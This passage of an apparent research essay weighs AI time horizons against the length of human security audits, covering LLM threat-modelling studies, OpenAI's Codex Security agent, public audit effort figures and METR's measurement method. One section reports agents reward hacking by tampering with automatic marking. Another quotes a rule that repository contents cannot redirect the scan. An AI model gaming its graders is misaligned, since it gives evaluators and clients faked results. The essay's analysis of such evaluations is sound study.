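| STRIDE | 6 | 98.7% | 88.8% |
| OWASP Top 10, a list of common web risks | 10 | 90.0% | 71.8% |
| MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques | Hundreds | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| CWE, a catalogue of coding and design weaknesses | Hundreds | 39.1% | 27.9% |

The scores drop from near-perfect in the first row as the labels become more specific. The first row has only six labels, so a model that named all of them for every system would match every STRIDE label the engineers used. It would lose no points for threats it invented, because recall doesn't count them. A provider also learns almost nothing from being told that its file service has a risk of "information disclosure". To direct a search, it would need labels closer to those in the lower rows, where the best model matched half of the reference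 or less.

Munshi and colleagues also compared the wording of the answers with that of the engineers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest in meaning in three of the four set-ups, which the researchers took as a sign that it may find the right threats but describe them differently. Automatic similarity measures are weak evidence for that, because sentences with opposite meanings can share nearly all their words, as "support staff can open any file" and "support staff can open no file" do.

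When GPT-4.1 had no worked examples, the diagram code raised its STRIDE score from 95.1% to 97.4%. Worked examples sometimes lowered scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 98.4% to 92.9% when it had the diagram code, and the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell from 57.6% to 19.6%. Because the form of the question can change scores this much, it is risky to treat any one score as a measure of a model's ability.

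These scores have no human baseline. The two engineers produced one threat model together, so nobody knows how closely a third engineer would have matched it, and matching half of the ATT&CK labels might be a respectable result. All six language models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. Infrastructure code covers only part of what an auditor must understand. It might show that the file store is open to the internet, but the rule about support staff is in the application's own code and in the contract.

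*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models, in 52 configurations, on the narrower task of classifying threats to 5G mobile networks by STRIDE category. Some of the models had extra training in telecommunications or security. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. These results are compatible with the 98.7% for GPT-4.1, because choosing the right category for one threat is harder than mentioning every category that applies somewhere in a system. Choosing the category is also a small part of threat modelling, since somebody has to think of the threat first.

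Neither experiment tested whether a threat model helps anyone find a vulnerability.

### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI has built a product that depends on threat models being useful. The product, an agent that searches repositories for vulnerabilities, was announced as Aardvark in 2025 and renamed Codex Security in March 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads the whole repository and writes a threat model of the project's design and security objectives. It then checks the repository's history and each new commit (a recorded change to the code) against that model. When it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated copy of the software, and it proposes a fix for people to review. These steps follow nearly the same order as those of the harness proposed in the 2025 argument.

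According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, the agent starts its first draft by using a language model to summarise the architecture and entry points and classify the type of repository. Specialised extractors then pull out further details, and the agent merges everything into one overview. The result is short; the sample in OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* has four sentences on what a service accepts, which other services it relies on and where to focus the review. A version for the file service might read: "Employees of many companies store files here. Support staff may open a file only after the customer agrees. Focus on access between companies, the support console and the preview job."

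An agent is least likely to get the second of those sentences right by itself. If it reads `or user.is_support` in the code, it may well conclude that support staff are supposed to have access. OpenAI therefore lets users edit the threat model and recommends doing so first when the findings seem off. *Codex Security now in research preview* adds that when a user changes how critical a finding is, the agent can use that correction to refine the threat model for later scans.

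OpenAI also offers the search as an add-on for its coding agent, as *Codex Security plugin* describes. The instructions for the add-on's threat-modelling step are public, and Tessl's *threat-model* page has a copy. Under these instructions, the agent must leave a user's threat model unchanged unless the user asks for a revision. If the project's own security policy is specific enough, the agent may use that instead of writing a new threat model. If it writes one, it must check the model against the source code and keep guesses separate from findings. It must also treat the contents of a repository as material to analyse, with no authority to change how the scan works. This seems a sensible precaution, because the agent may take its definition of a flaw from a file in the code it is inspecting.

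OpenAI's published performance figures are all for the product as a whole. Aardvark found 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. During Codex Security's trial period, the false positive rate fell by more than half, and the rate of findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. The threat model may have contributed to these results, particularly the severity ratings, which depend on what the software is for. But the agent also tests its findings, and OpenAI improved other parts of the product over the same months. OpenAI reports no comparison of scans with and without the threat model, and nobody else appears to have published one.

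The closest thing to a comparison comes from practitioners. devansh reports finding over 30 vulnerabilities in about two months, starting each audit with a short threat model that a language model helped to write. One target was Better-Hub, an alternative website for browsing GitHub, which had no published flaws to learn from. devansh described its design to the model, which identified three risky areas, and searches of those areas found eleven vulnerabilities. But devansh also limited each search to a small part of the code and followed up promising answers with further questions, so we don't know how much the threat model contributed. Anthropic's search of Firefox, which devansh describes as having almost no scaffolding, found 22 vulnerabilities in about two weeks. Even that search involved a little threat modelling, because somebody chose to start with the JavaScript engine on the grounds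 that it was critical and could be studied in isolation.

Nesbitt saw less noise in the scans of curl than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy, and credits the list of exclusions in curl's policy. This was an informal comparison between different projects, and curl's code had already been through years of fuzzing and audits. Curl's maintainers also wrote the policy themselves, so the comparison doesn't show what an agent's own draft would add.

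A scan that raises fewer false alarms may still miss real flaws. Suppose the file service's owner marks the finding about support staff as unimportant, and the agent notes that support access is trusted. If a programmer later makes a mistake that lets customers set `is_support` on their own accounts, the agent might apply the note too broadly and dismiss that flaw too. A fair test would have to count flaws missed this way as well as false alarms avoided.

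## How long an audit takes

The 2025 argument assumes that an expert needs at least a few days to audit an unfamiliar codebase. Audit firms publish some of their reports, often with the time the work took, so outsiders can compare this assumption with practice. They have to be careful about the units of time and about why the auditors stopped.

### Person-days and calendar days

A person-day is one person's working day, though firms often just write "days". *Cure53 Security Assessment of Ente Platform, Cryptography & Infra* (Heiderich, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports fourteen days of work on Ente, an encrypted photo storage service. Four people did the work in a single calendar week, so these must be person-days, an average of three and a half per person.

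Accounts of a 2017 audit of OpenVPN, a program that connects computers over an encrypted link, confuse person-days with calendar days. Quarkslab's *Security assessment of OpenVPN* puts the French firm's effort at 50 man-days by three engineers between 15 February and 7 April, or 400 hours at eight hours a day. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that arranged the audit, gave the total as 50 days or "around 1000 hours" in ExpressVPN's *An interview with OSTIF, the team behind the OpenVPN audit*. SecurityWeek wrote of a 50-day period. A thousand hours would be about right if each engineer had worked for 50 days, but there were only 38 weekdays between those dates, so 400 hours is much more likely. Using 1000 hours as a human baseline would make the task look two and a half times as long as it was.

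Multiplying team size by calendar time can also mislead, because auditors may work on several projects at once. Trail of Bits' *Every part of the report does a job* uses an invented audit in which four engineers take ten weeks but put in a total of ten person-weeks, a quarter of full-time work. Quarkslab's three engineers worked fewer than half of the 114 person-days available over those 38 weekdays.

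### Eleven public audits

The table below lists eleven audits with a public effort figure. They are a convenience sample, meaning they were easy to find and may not be typical. Eight are by one firm, Cure53 in Berlin. Cure53 (2026) tested the staff-feedback service Small Improvements, Luders, Weißer and colleagues tested the web application Tequity, and Cure53 (2025) did a smaller audit of Project 11's web application. Heiderich, Wege and colleagues (2025), in *Cure53 Security Assessment of IDZ Crypto Libraries, Mobile & Web*, covered a wide range of IDZ's applications and the cryptographic code they use. Cure53 (2026) reviewed ExpressAI, an AI chat service. The password manager Psono appears twice. Psono's *Security Audit 2025* (2025) covers its browser add-ons and server, and Cure53 (2026) examined its console a year later.

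The other three are Quarkslab's audit and two that Trail of Bits announced in its newsletter. Trail of Bits audited Private Processing, which runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, and part of the encryption library of Discord, a chat service.

| Software | Effort as stated | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Project 11 | 5 days, 2 people | 5 |
| Psono add-ons and server | 12 days, 5 people | 12 |
| Psono console | 12.5 days, 4 people | 12.5 |
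| Small Improvements | 14 person-days, 4 people | 14 |
| Ente | 14 days, 4 people | 14 |
| Discord encryption library | 3 engineer-weeks | 15 |
| IDZ | 21 days | 21 |
| ExpressAI | 22 days, 5 people | 22 |
| Tequity | 29 person-days, 8 people | 29 |
| OpenVPN 2.4 | 50 man-days, 3 people | 50 |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | 12 engineer-weeks | 60 |

The median audit took 15 person-days, or 120 hours, and the range is 40 to 480 hours. The premise therefore holds for every audit in the table as a description of what clients buy, but an individual reviewer often spends less time. In the seven Cure53 audits with a stated team size, the average per person was between 2.4 and 4.4 days. This range assumes that when Psono described a five-person team at work "over the course of twelve days", it meant 12 person-days in total, which is how Cure53 used "days" for Ente. Psono could also have meant 60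 person-days.

The sample probably leans towards well-maintained software, since a company with an embarrassing report has less reason to publish it. Some of the auditors may also have known the product already, in which case they might have needed less time than a newcomer. Cure53's reports on Ente, Project 11 and the Psono console are labelled ENT-02, P11-02 and PSO-03, which suggests that it had worked for all three clients before.

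Person-days also don't show how closely anyone read the code. A single reviewer would have to read about 150 lines a minute, eight hours a day, to get through a million lines in 14 days. The same 14 days could be more than enough for a small web application.

More effort doesn't reliably produce more findings either, as five of the audits show:

| Software | Person-days | Findings |
|---|---|---|
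| Psono add-ons and server | 12 | 8, from low to high severity |
| Psono console | 12.5 | 12, none above low |
| Discord encryption library | 15 | No security issues |
| OpenVPN 2.4 | 50 | 7 main issues: 1 high, 1 medium, 4 low, 1 informational |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | 60 | 28, of which 8 high |

Trail of Bits found nothing wrong with Discord's code and praised its organisation and documentation. Cure53 spent slightly less time on Psono's console and reported twelve findings. But Psono's *Security Audit 2026* (2026) notes that none was rated above low severity, so the difference may partly reflect what each firm considers worth reporting.

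### What makes an audit stop

Auditors usually stop when they have used up the time the client paid for, because an audit has no equivalent of the flag that a player produces to finish a CTF exercise.

Cure53 set aside five days for Project 11 and considered that ample. When the client withdrew the admin panel partway through Cure53's review of the Aurorium apps, Cure53 spread the days planned for it over the other four parts, so the total effort stayed the same even though there was less code to review. Quarkslab had planned to cover OpenVPN for Android but had too little time, so it left out the code specific to that version.

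Auditors call a fixed allowance like this a time box. VidraSec's *Penetration Test of the Example Web Application* (2026), a small firm's sample report, has a time box of five person-days. The firms don't claim to find everything within such an allowance. SRLabs' *OpenVPN v2.7 Security Audit* (2026) carries a disclaimer that it doesn't guarantee an exhaustive list of vulnerabilities. Another team called its OpenVPN review a "limited engagement" in a report on the website of the VPN company Private Internet Access.

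According to slides that Dicken presented, the average OSTIF engagement cost about $74,000. OSTIF (2025) published 24 audits that year, with 231 findings that affected security, or just under ten per audit. Serious findings are much rarer. OSTIF's *Improving Security Posture of Critical Open Source Projects* (2026) covers a programme that spent $642,000 and produced 66 findings, only six of them critical or high. That is $107,000 per serious finding, although the money also paid for other work, such as better fuzzing. Three of the six came from one project, the package collection conda-forge, so several of the other audits must have produced none.

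The "days" in the 2025 argument therefore depend partly on clients' budgets. If clients bought twice as much time, audits would take twice as long, and the auditors would probably find more.

### What successive audits of OpenVPN missed

An audit can end with a serious bug still in the code, as happened with OpenVPN 2.4. A team under the cryptographer Matthew Green examined that version between December 2016 and February 2017, and Quarkslab then audited it too. According to The Register's *Good news, OpenVPN fans* (2017), Quarkslab found two bugs that Green's team had missed. One allowed an attacker who had not logged in to shut down a server by sending it a packet of unexpected size. Quarkslab rated this bug high in severity and easy to trigger.

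Trail of Bits audited OpenVPN again in 2023. In October 2025, four researchers at SRLabs began a 16-week audit of version 2.7. They reported 18 findings: one critical, four medium, nine low and four informational. Heuse recalls in *OpenVPN 2.7 security audit* that his team had expected to spend weeks reading clean code.

The critical flaw was in a single line. When a packet arrives, the server should compare its session number with several possible values and accept the packet if any of them matches. The comparison function returns zero for a match, but the code treated nonzero results as success, so it accepted a packet if any value differed from the session number. At least one always did, so an attacker could flood the server with fake packets until it ran out of resources.

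This mistake had been in the code since May 2022, so the 2023 auditors may have missed it, unless that line was outside their scope. But they can't be blamed for every other flaw, because more than a third of the findings were in a Windows service with a lot of new code. Heuse thinks the earlier auditors would have caught those flaws if they had seen that code.

SRLabs' audit isn't in the table because its 16 weeks are calendar time. Four people working full time would have put in 320 person-days, but the true figure may be much lower.

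### Measuring length without a budget

If an audit has no natural end, evaluators have to choose one. The easiest endpoint to choose is a reviewer's first important finding. That endpoint suits an attacker, who may need only one way in. Heuse writes that findings began to surface "within the first weeks", but doesn't say when the critical one did.

This measure is hard to apply to audits that find nothing important. Suppose three teams find their first important flaw after 2, 5 and 8 days, and a fourth stops after 15 days without finding one. The three successful audits average 5 days. But the fourth team would have needed more than 15 days, so the average over all four is more than 7.5 days. If the fourth codebase has no important flaw, there is no time to first flaw to measure. Discord's library may be such a codebase.

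A client would learn more from how long a reviewer takes to reach a stated recall, meaning a set share of the known flaws. For example, an evaluator could take a codebase with ten known important flaws and record when the reviewer has found eight of them. The flaws could be planted, or they could be ones that other people found later. Green's team would have lost marks under the second method for missing Quarkslab's two bugs.

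Two independent reviews of the same code also give a rough estimate of how many flaws it contains. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws. If the second reviewer also found half of all the flaws, the total is 20, which is 12 × 10 ÷ 6. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly. For software, the estimate tends to be too low because both reviewers find the easy flaws, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

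Without a list, an evaluator could wait until new findings become rare, for example until three days pass without an important one, though this may only mean that the reviewers have run out of ideas. Manual review produced most of SRLabs' findings. The team also used fuzzing, static analysis and, at the end, language models, and Heuse says that each method caught problems the others missed. Reviewers who knew only one method would have stopped finding flaws sooner and left more of them in the code. The choice of reviewers matters for the same reason. Two of the four researchers studied the Windows service as closely as their colleagues studied the encryption, and Heuse credits them with finding flaws that a team of protocol specialists might have ignored.

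Recall fits the 2025 argument best, because the commenter was writing about the important flaws in a codebase, not just the first one a reviewer finds. The person-days in the table are a looser measure, because they count how long auditors worked, and the number of flaws they missed is unknown.

### The cost of not knowing the code

A newcomer has to spend part of the audit learning how the software works, most of which a maintainer could skip. Quarkslab described OpenVPN's source code as monolithic and difficult to understand, and thought the lack of developer documentation made it harder. Nearly nine years later, SRLabs found places where the documentation contradicted the code or itself, which made the code hard to follow without asking the developers.

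Larger teams spend more total time getting oriented, because every member has to learn the code. If each reviewer needed a day for this, the four at Ente would have spent 4 of their 14 person-days on it, nearly 30%. One person doing the whole audit would have spent 1 day in 14, or 7%, but would have needed almost three weeks to finish. The one-day figure is invented, and it is surely too low for OpenVPN. Still, a large team's person-days probably overstate the time a single expert would need for the same work.

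Researchers could measure the gap directly by timing a maintainer and an equally skilled newcomer on the same task. The maintainer wouldn't necessarily do better at everything. OpenVPN's own developers missed the reversed comparison in their code for more than three years, perhaps because people who know what a line is meant to do are less likely to check whether it does.

Learning the code and finding flaws also overlap, so they are difficult to time separately. Trail of Bits' *Securing open-source infrastructure with OSTIF* (2024) describes an audit of curl that began with a threat model. Writing it taught the auditors how curl's components work together and helped them decide which ones to fuzz and read first. They found 14 issues, including two high-severity memory flaws discovered by fuzzing. The days they spent on the threat model count as both learning the code and finding flaws.

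SRLabs also began with a threat model. Its researchers rated how much damage each threat could do and how feasible each attack would be, then combined the ratings into a severity. Heuse includes the threat modelling in the 16 weeks and gives no separate figure for it. Munshi and colleagues report an average of about 25 hours per cloud system, but this is only an upper limit for the threat model, and their engineers didn't have to reconstruct the design from code.

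It is just as hard to say how long it takes to find a single difficult flaw. Someone who knows the comparison function could spot OpenVPN's mistake within a minute of looking at the right line. Counting only that minute would be misleading, because the researchers reached the line after marking the session check as a priority in their threat model, and they recognised the flaw because they knew what the check was for.

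Dividing an audit's effort by its number of high-severity findings gives a crude average of 60 hours per finding for WhatsApp and 400 for OpenVPN 2.4. Both averages include time the auditors spent on less serious flaws and on code that turned out to be sound.

### Expert time for the comparison with AI

Claims about how much faster AI finds vulnerabilities need a figure for how long people take, with a clear statement of what that figure measures. Security Magazine's *AI Models are Finding Vulnerabilities Faster* (2026) relays a report by the security companies SentinelOne and Tenable that frontier models shorten vulnerability discovery "from months to hours". The months could be a team's calendar time, one person's working time, or the period for which a flaw went unnoticed, so the figure can't be used as a measure of expert time. These periods can differ widely. OpenVPN's critical flaw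 went unnoticed for over 40 months, while Quarkslab's whole audit took two and a half months of one person's work.

The effort figures in the table have a clearer meaning, though they overstate the time needed in some ways and probably understate it in another. They include preparation and report writing, and for large teams they count the time each member spends learning the same material. But an expert who had to reach a high recall would probably need longer than the budget allowed. With those reservations, a reasonable range for one audit is 40 to 480 hours of expert time, with 120 hours as the middle value.

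## What a time horizon measures and where it stands

The second premise of the 2025 argument is that AI systems can work productively only for periods far shorter than an audit. Much of the evidence comes from METR, which measures each system's time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

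### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. A program marks all the answers.

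The researchers paid skilled people, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed after 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is 2 hours. A fourth person who gives up after six hours does not affect the figure. For 21 tasks without timed attempts, the researchers estimated the length.

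Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. Every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the researchers set a pass mark meant to represent human performance.

Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's results. It gives the probability p(t) that the agent succeeds on a task of expert time t:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

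Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting finds the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is the same size step as going from ten to twenty.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 10 hours. When t is 40, the two logarithms cancel, so the exponential is 1 and p is 1/2. The 80% horizon determines β. For p to be 0.8 when t is 10, the exponential must equal 1/4, so β(log₂ 40 − log₂ 10) must equal ln 4. The difference between the logarithms is 2, so β = (ln 4)/2, or about 0.69. On an 80-hour task, the difference is −1, the exponential is 2, and the agent's probability of success is 1/3.

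With this particular β the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), which makes the other values easy to work out:

| Expert time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 98% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 33% |
| 120 hours | 25% |
| 480 hours | 8% |

The last two rows are the median and the longest of the public audits in "How long an audit takes". They show only what the curve would predict. METR's first set of tasks stopped at 30 hours, and the curve may not keep its shape beyond the tasks it was fitted to.

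### What the number leaves out

An agent may consistently succeed on some tasks of a given length and consistently fail on others, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean it has an even chance on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the last group.

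A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and the gap can be wider. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% for that model and 27 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. In the worked example, the 99% point would be 24 minutes.

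The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. So an agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in an afternoon.

The token budget is a third quantity, the amount of text an agent may read and write in one attempt. METR stops each attempt at a token and time limit, then checks whether the agent had enough tokens. If it didn't, the measured horizon would be too short. A claim that an AI system can "sustain" two days of work could refer to any of these three quantities, and the 2025 argument depends on the first.

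A large budget helps only if the agent keeps making progress as it spends. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried to measure this. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from code that volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimated the budget at which a human would start to get more improvement for the same money. These estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human side is very uncertain because it rests on two interviews and a language model's estimates.

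METR also defines long tasks strictly. It counts solving a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work. It treats searching a huge text for a few hidden items the same way. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. An audit involves some of both kinds of work, as discussed in "Whether an audit is one long task or many short ones".

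### From one hour to the limit of the tests

The table below shows the 50% horizon up to spring 2026. METR expanded its tasks from 170 to 228 during this period, so small differences between rows mean little. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger set. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, collects several of the other values, and Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports the last one.

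| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | Lee |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1 hour | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | Lee |
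| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | About 16 hours | Faster, Please! |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that the pace had picked up in 2024. Later results support them. The horizon rose from one hour to sixteen in a little over a year, which is four doublings, or one every three to four months. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, cite a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025 among their reasons for updating an international safety report early.

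The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available. The larger task set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

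A later outside reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the people timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals differ from one another. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some people fail is longer than one would estimate from the successful attempts alone.

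In a second re-analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They instead estimated each task's difficulty from how 26 AI systems did on it. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means METR's chart overstates early progress. The growth since early 2025 has all been above 30 minutes, where the original assumption works fairly well.

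### The report of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on work related to AI research. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so errors in those times matter at least as much as before.

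Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's own researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Models have still improved at designing tests. Newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the researchers finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the contributors, expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish.

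These results matter for audits because an audit includes both kinds of work. A program can check whether a forged cookie gets past a login, but a person has to judge whether support staff should be able to read a law firm's files.

Kwa and colleagues rated the longest tasks in the original set for "messiness", using 16 features such as a changing environment or limited resources. At equal length, models did worse on the messier tasks. But they improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

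### When agents cheat

An agent can sometimes pass METR's automatic marking without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the marking program. This is called reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious attempts and decide whether to change the score. Their decision can greatly affect the result, and METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced three different time horizons because of cheating.

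One set of attempts can produce three different time horizons. In an invented example, an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving four honestly, cheating on three and failing three. If the curve has the same slope as in the worked example, the horizon is 16 hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures.

| Treatment of the three cheated attempts | Successes and failures | 50% horizon |
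|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 4 and 6 | 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 4 and 3 | 21 hours |
| Count them as successes | 7 and 3 | 37 hours |

Counting cheating attempts as failures describes what the agent delivered, but it may underrate what the agent could do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes rewards the cheating. Leaving them out assumes that the agent would otherwise have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat more often on hard tasks. Counting them as failures is the most useful treatment for somebody buying an audit, because a faked finding is worth nothing to them.

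### Naam's objection

The writer Ramez Naam thinks that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that AI can complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

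Naam estimates horizons from benchmark scores using a rule of thumb based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubles with each gain of about five points on the index. Extending this pattern to newer models gives horizons 33 times longer than those estimated from OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than those estimated from Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts implied.

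OpenAI's own summary is more cheerful, though it comes from the same internal measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help:

| Estimated human work | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of success rate. Fitting a curve of METR's form to the two October figures, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The March figures give about 50 minutes and 13 minutes, so the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon barely moved. This calculation is rough, because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% values lie well outside both bands, but it suggests that Naam picked the measure on which progress looks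 slowest.

The 80% horizon is so short because success at OpenAI varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models. If agents often fail at even short tasks of one kind, their overall success rate may reach 80% only on very short tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

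Another part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR times people who are new to a task, and says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as taking a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An OpenAI researcher who knows the codebase would be much faster. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of changes to METR's own software, and outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted and were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, 16 minutes of their work might take a contractor between 80 minutes and nearly five hours. The benchmark estimate for OpenAI is nearly nine hours, so this would explain most, but not all, of the 33-fold gap.

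Naam puts this difference at up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or more to explain. The rest is probably because real requests are messy. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

### Premise 2 in March 2025 and now

In March 2025, security audits took much longer than the tasks AI agents could reliably complete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the usual ratio between the two horizons would put its 80% horizon at 10 to 15 minutes. The shortest audit in "How long an audit takes" took 40 hours. Using the slope from the worked example, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task about one time in 41. Even if its horizon were two or three times longer, it would still be unlikely to complete the task.

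The failures were also the kind the commenter had in mind. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed attempts by o1 and found that it had given up too early in half of them.

As of November 2026, the premise that AI time horizons are far shorter than security audits holds only for some kinds of work and some success rates. On METR's tasks, the best public measurement at a 50% success rate is about 16 hours, for a model from early in the year. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal capability index. Reviewers in Cure53's audits spent an average of 19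 to 35 hours each, so the horizon at a 50% success rate is roughly as long as one reviewer's share of an audit.

The premise still holds for anyone who needs reliability. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, a tenth of the length of the shortest audit. The premise also holds for whole audits of typical length, since an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have only about a one in four chance of completing the median audit, which takes 120 hours. If OpenAI's internal tasks are a better guide to real work than METR's, even the 50% horizon is only a couple of hours.

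An auditor of an unfamiliar codebase starts without context, as METR's contractors do, so the advantage that OpenAI's researchers have over a newcomer shouldn't count against the agent. But like OpenAI's tasks, audits are messy and much of the work needs judgement, which lowers success in both sets of data. The horizon for audits is probably between METR's and OpenAI's, though security work may differ from software work in general, as discussed in "Time horizons on security tasks".

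Even the lower figure, the rough 50% horizon from OpenAI's data, doubled about every five months between March and October 2026. At that pace it would go from 2.2 hours to 40 in a little under two years. Seven months of one company's data can't support a forecast, but they make it hard to treat the limit in premise 2 as fixed.

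## Time horizons on security tasks

METR's tasks mix cybersecurity with other software work, so its chart doesn't show how AI does on security alone. Sean Peters, Lyptus Research and the UK AI Security Institute have each applied METR's method to security tasks. The published 50% horizons run from six minutes in mid-2025 to over ten hours in early 2026. Some of that difference is progress, but much of it depends on whose completion times the researchers used for comparison and how much text they let the models read and write.

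### Peters's six minutes

Peters (2025) describes *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* as a rough research note, written mainly for his own learning. He is a software engineer and paid for the tests himself. He combined five sets of tasks from offensive security (the attacker's side of the work) and gave each model one attempt at each task.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
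|---|---|---|---|
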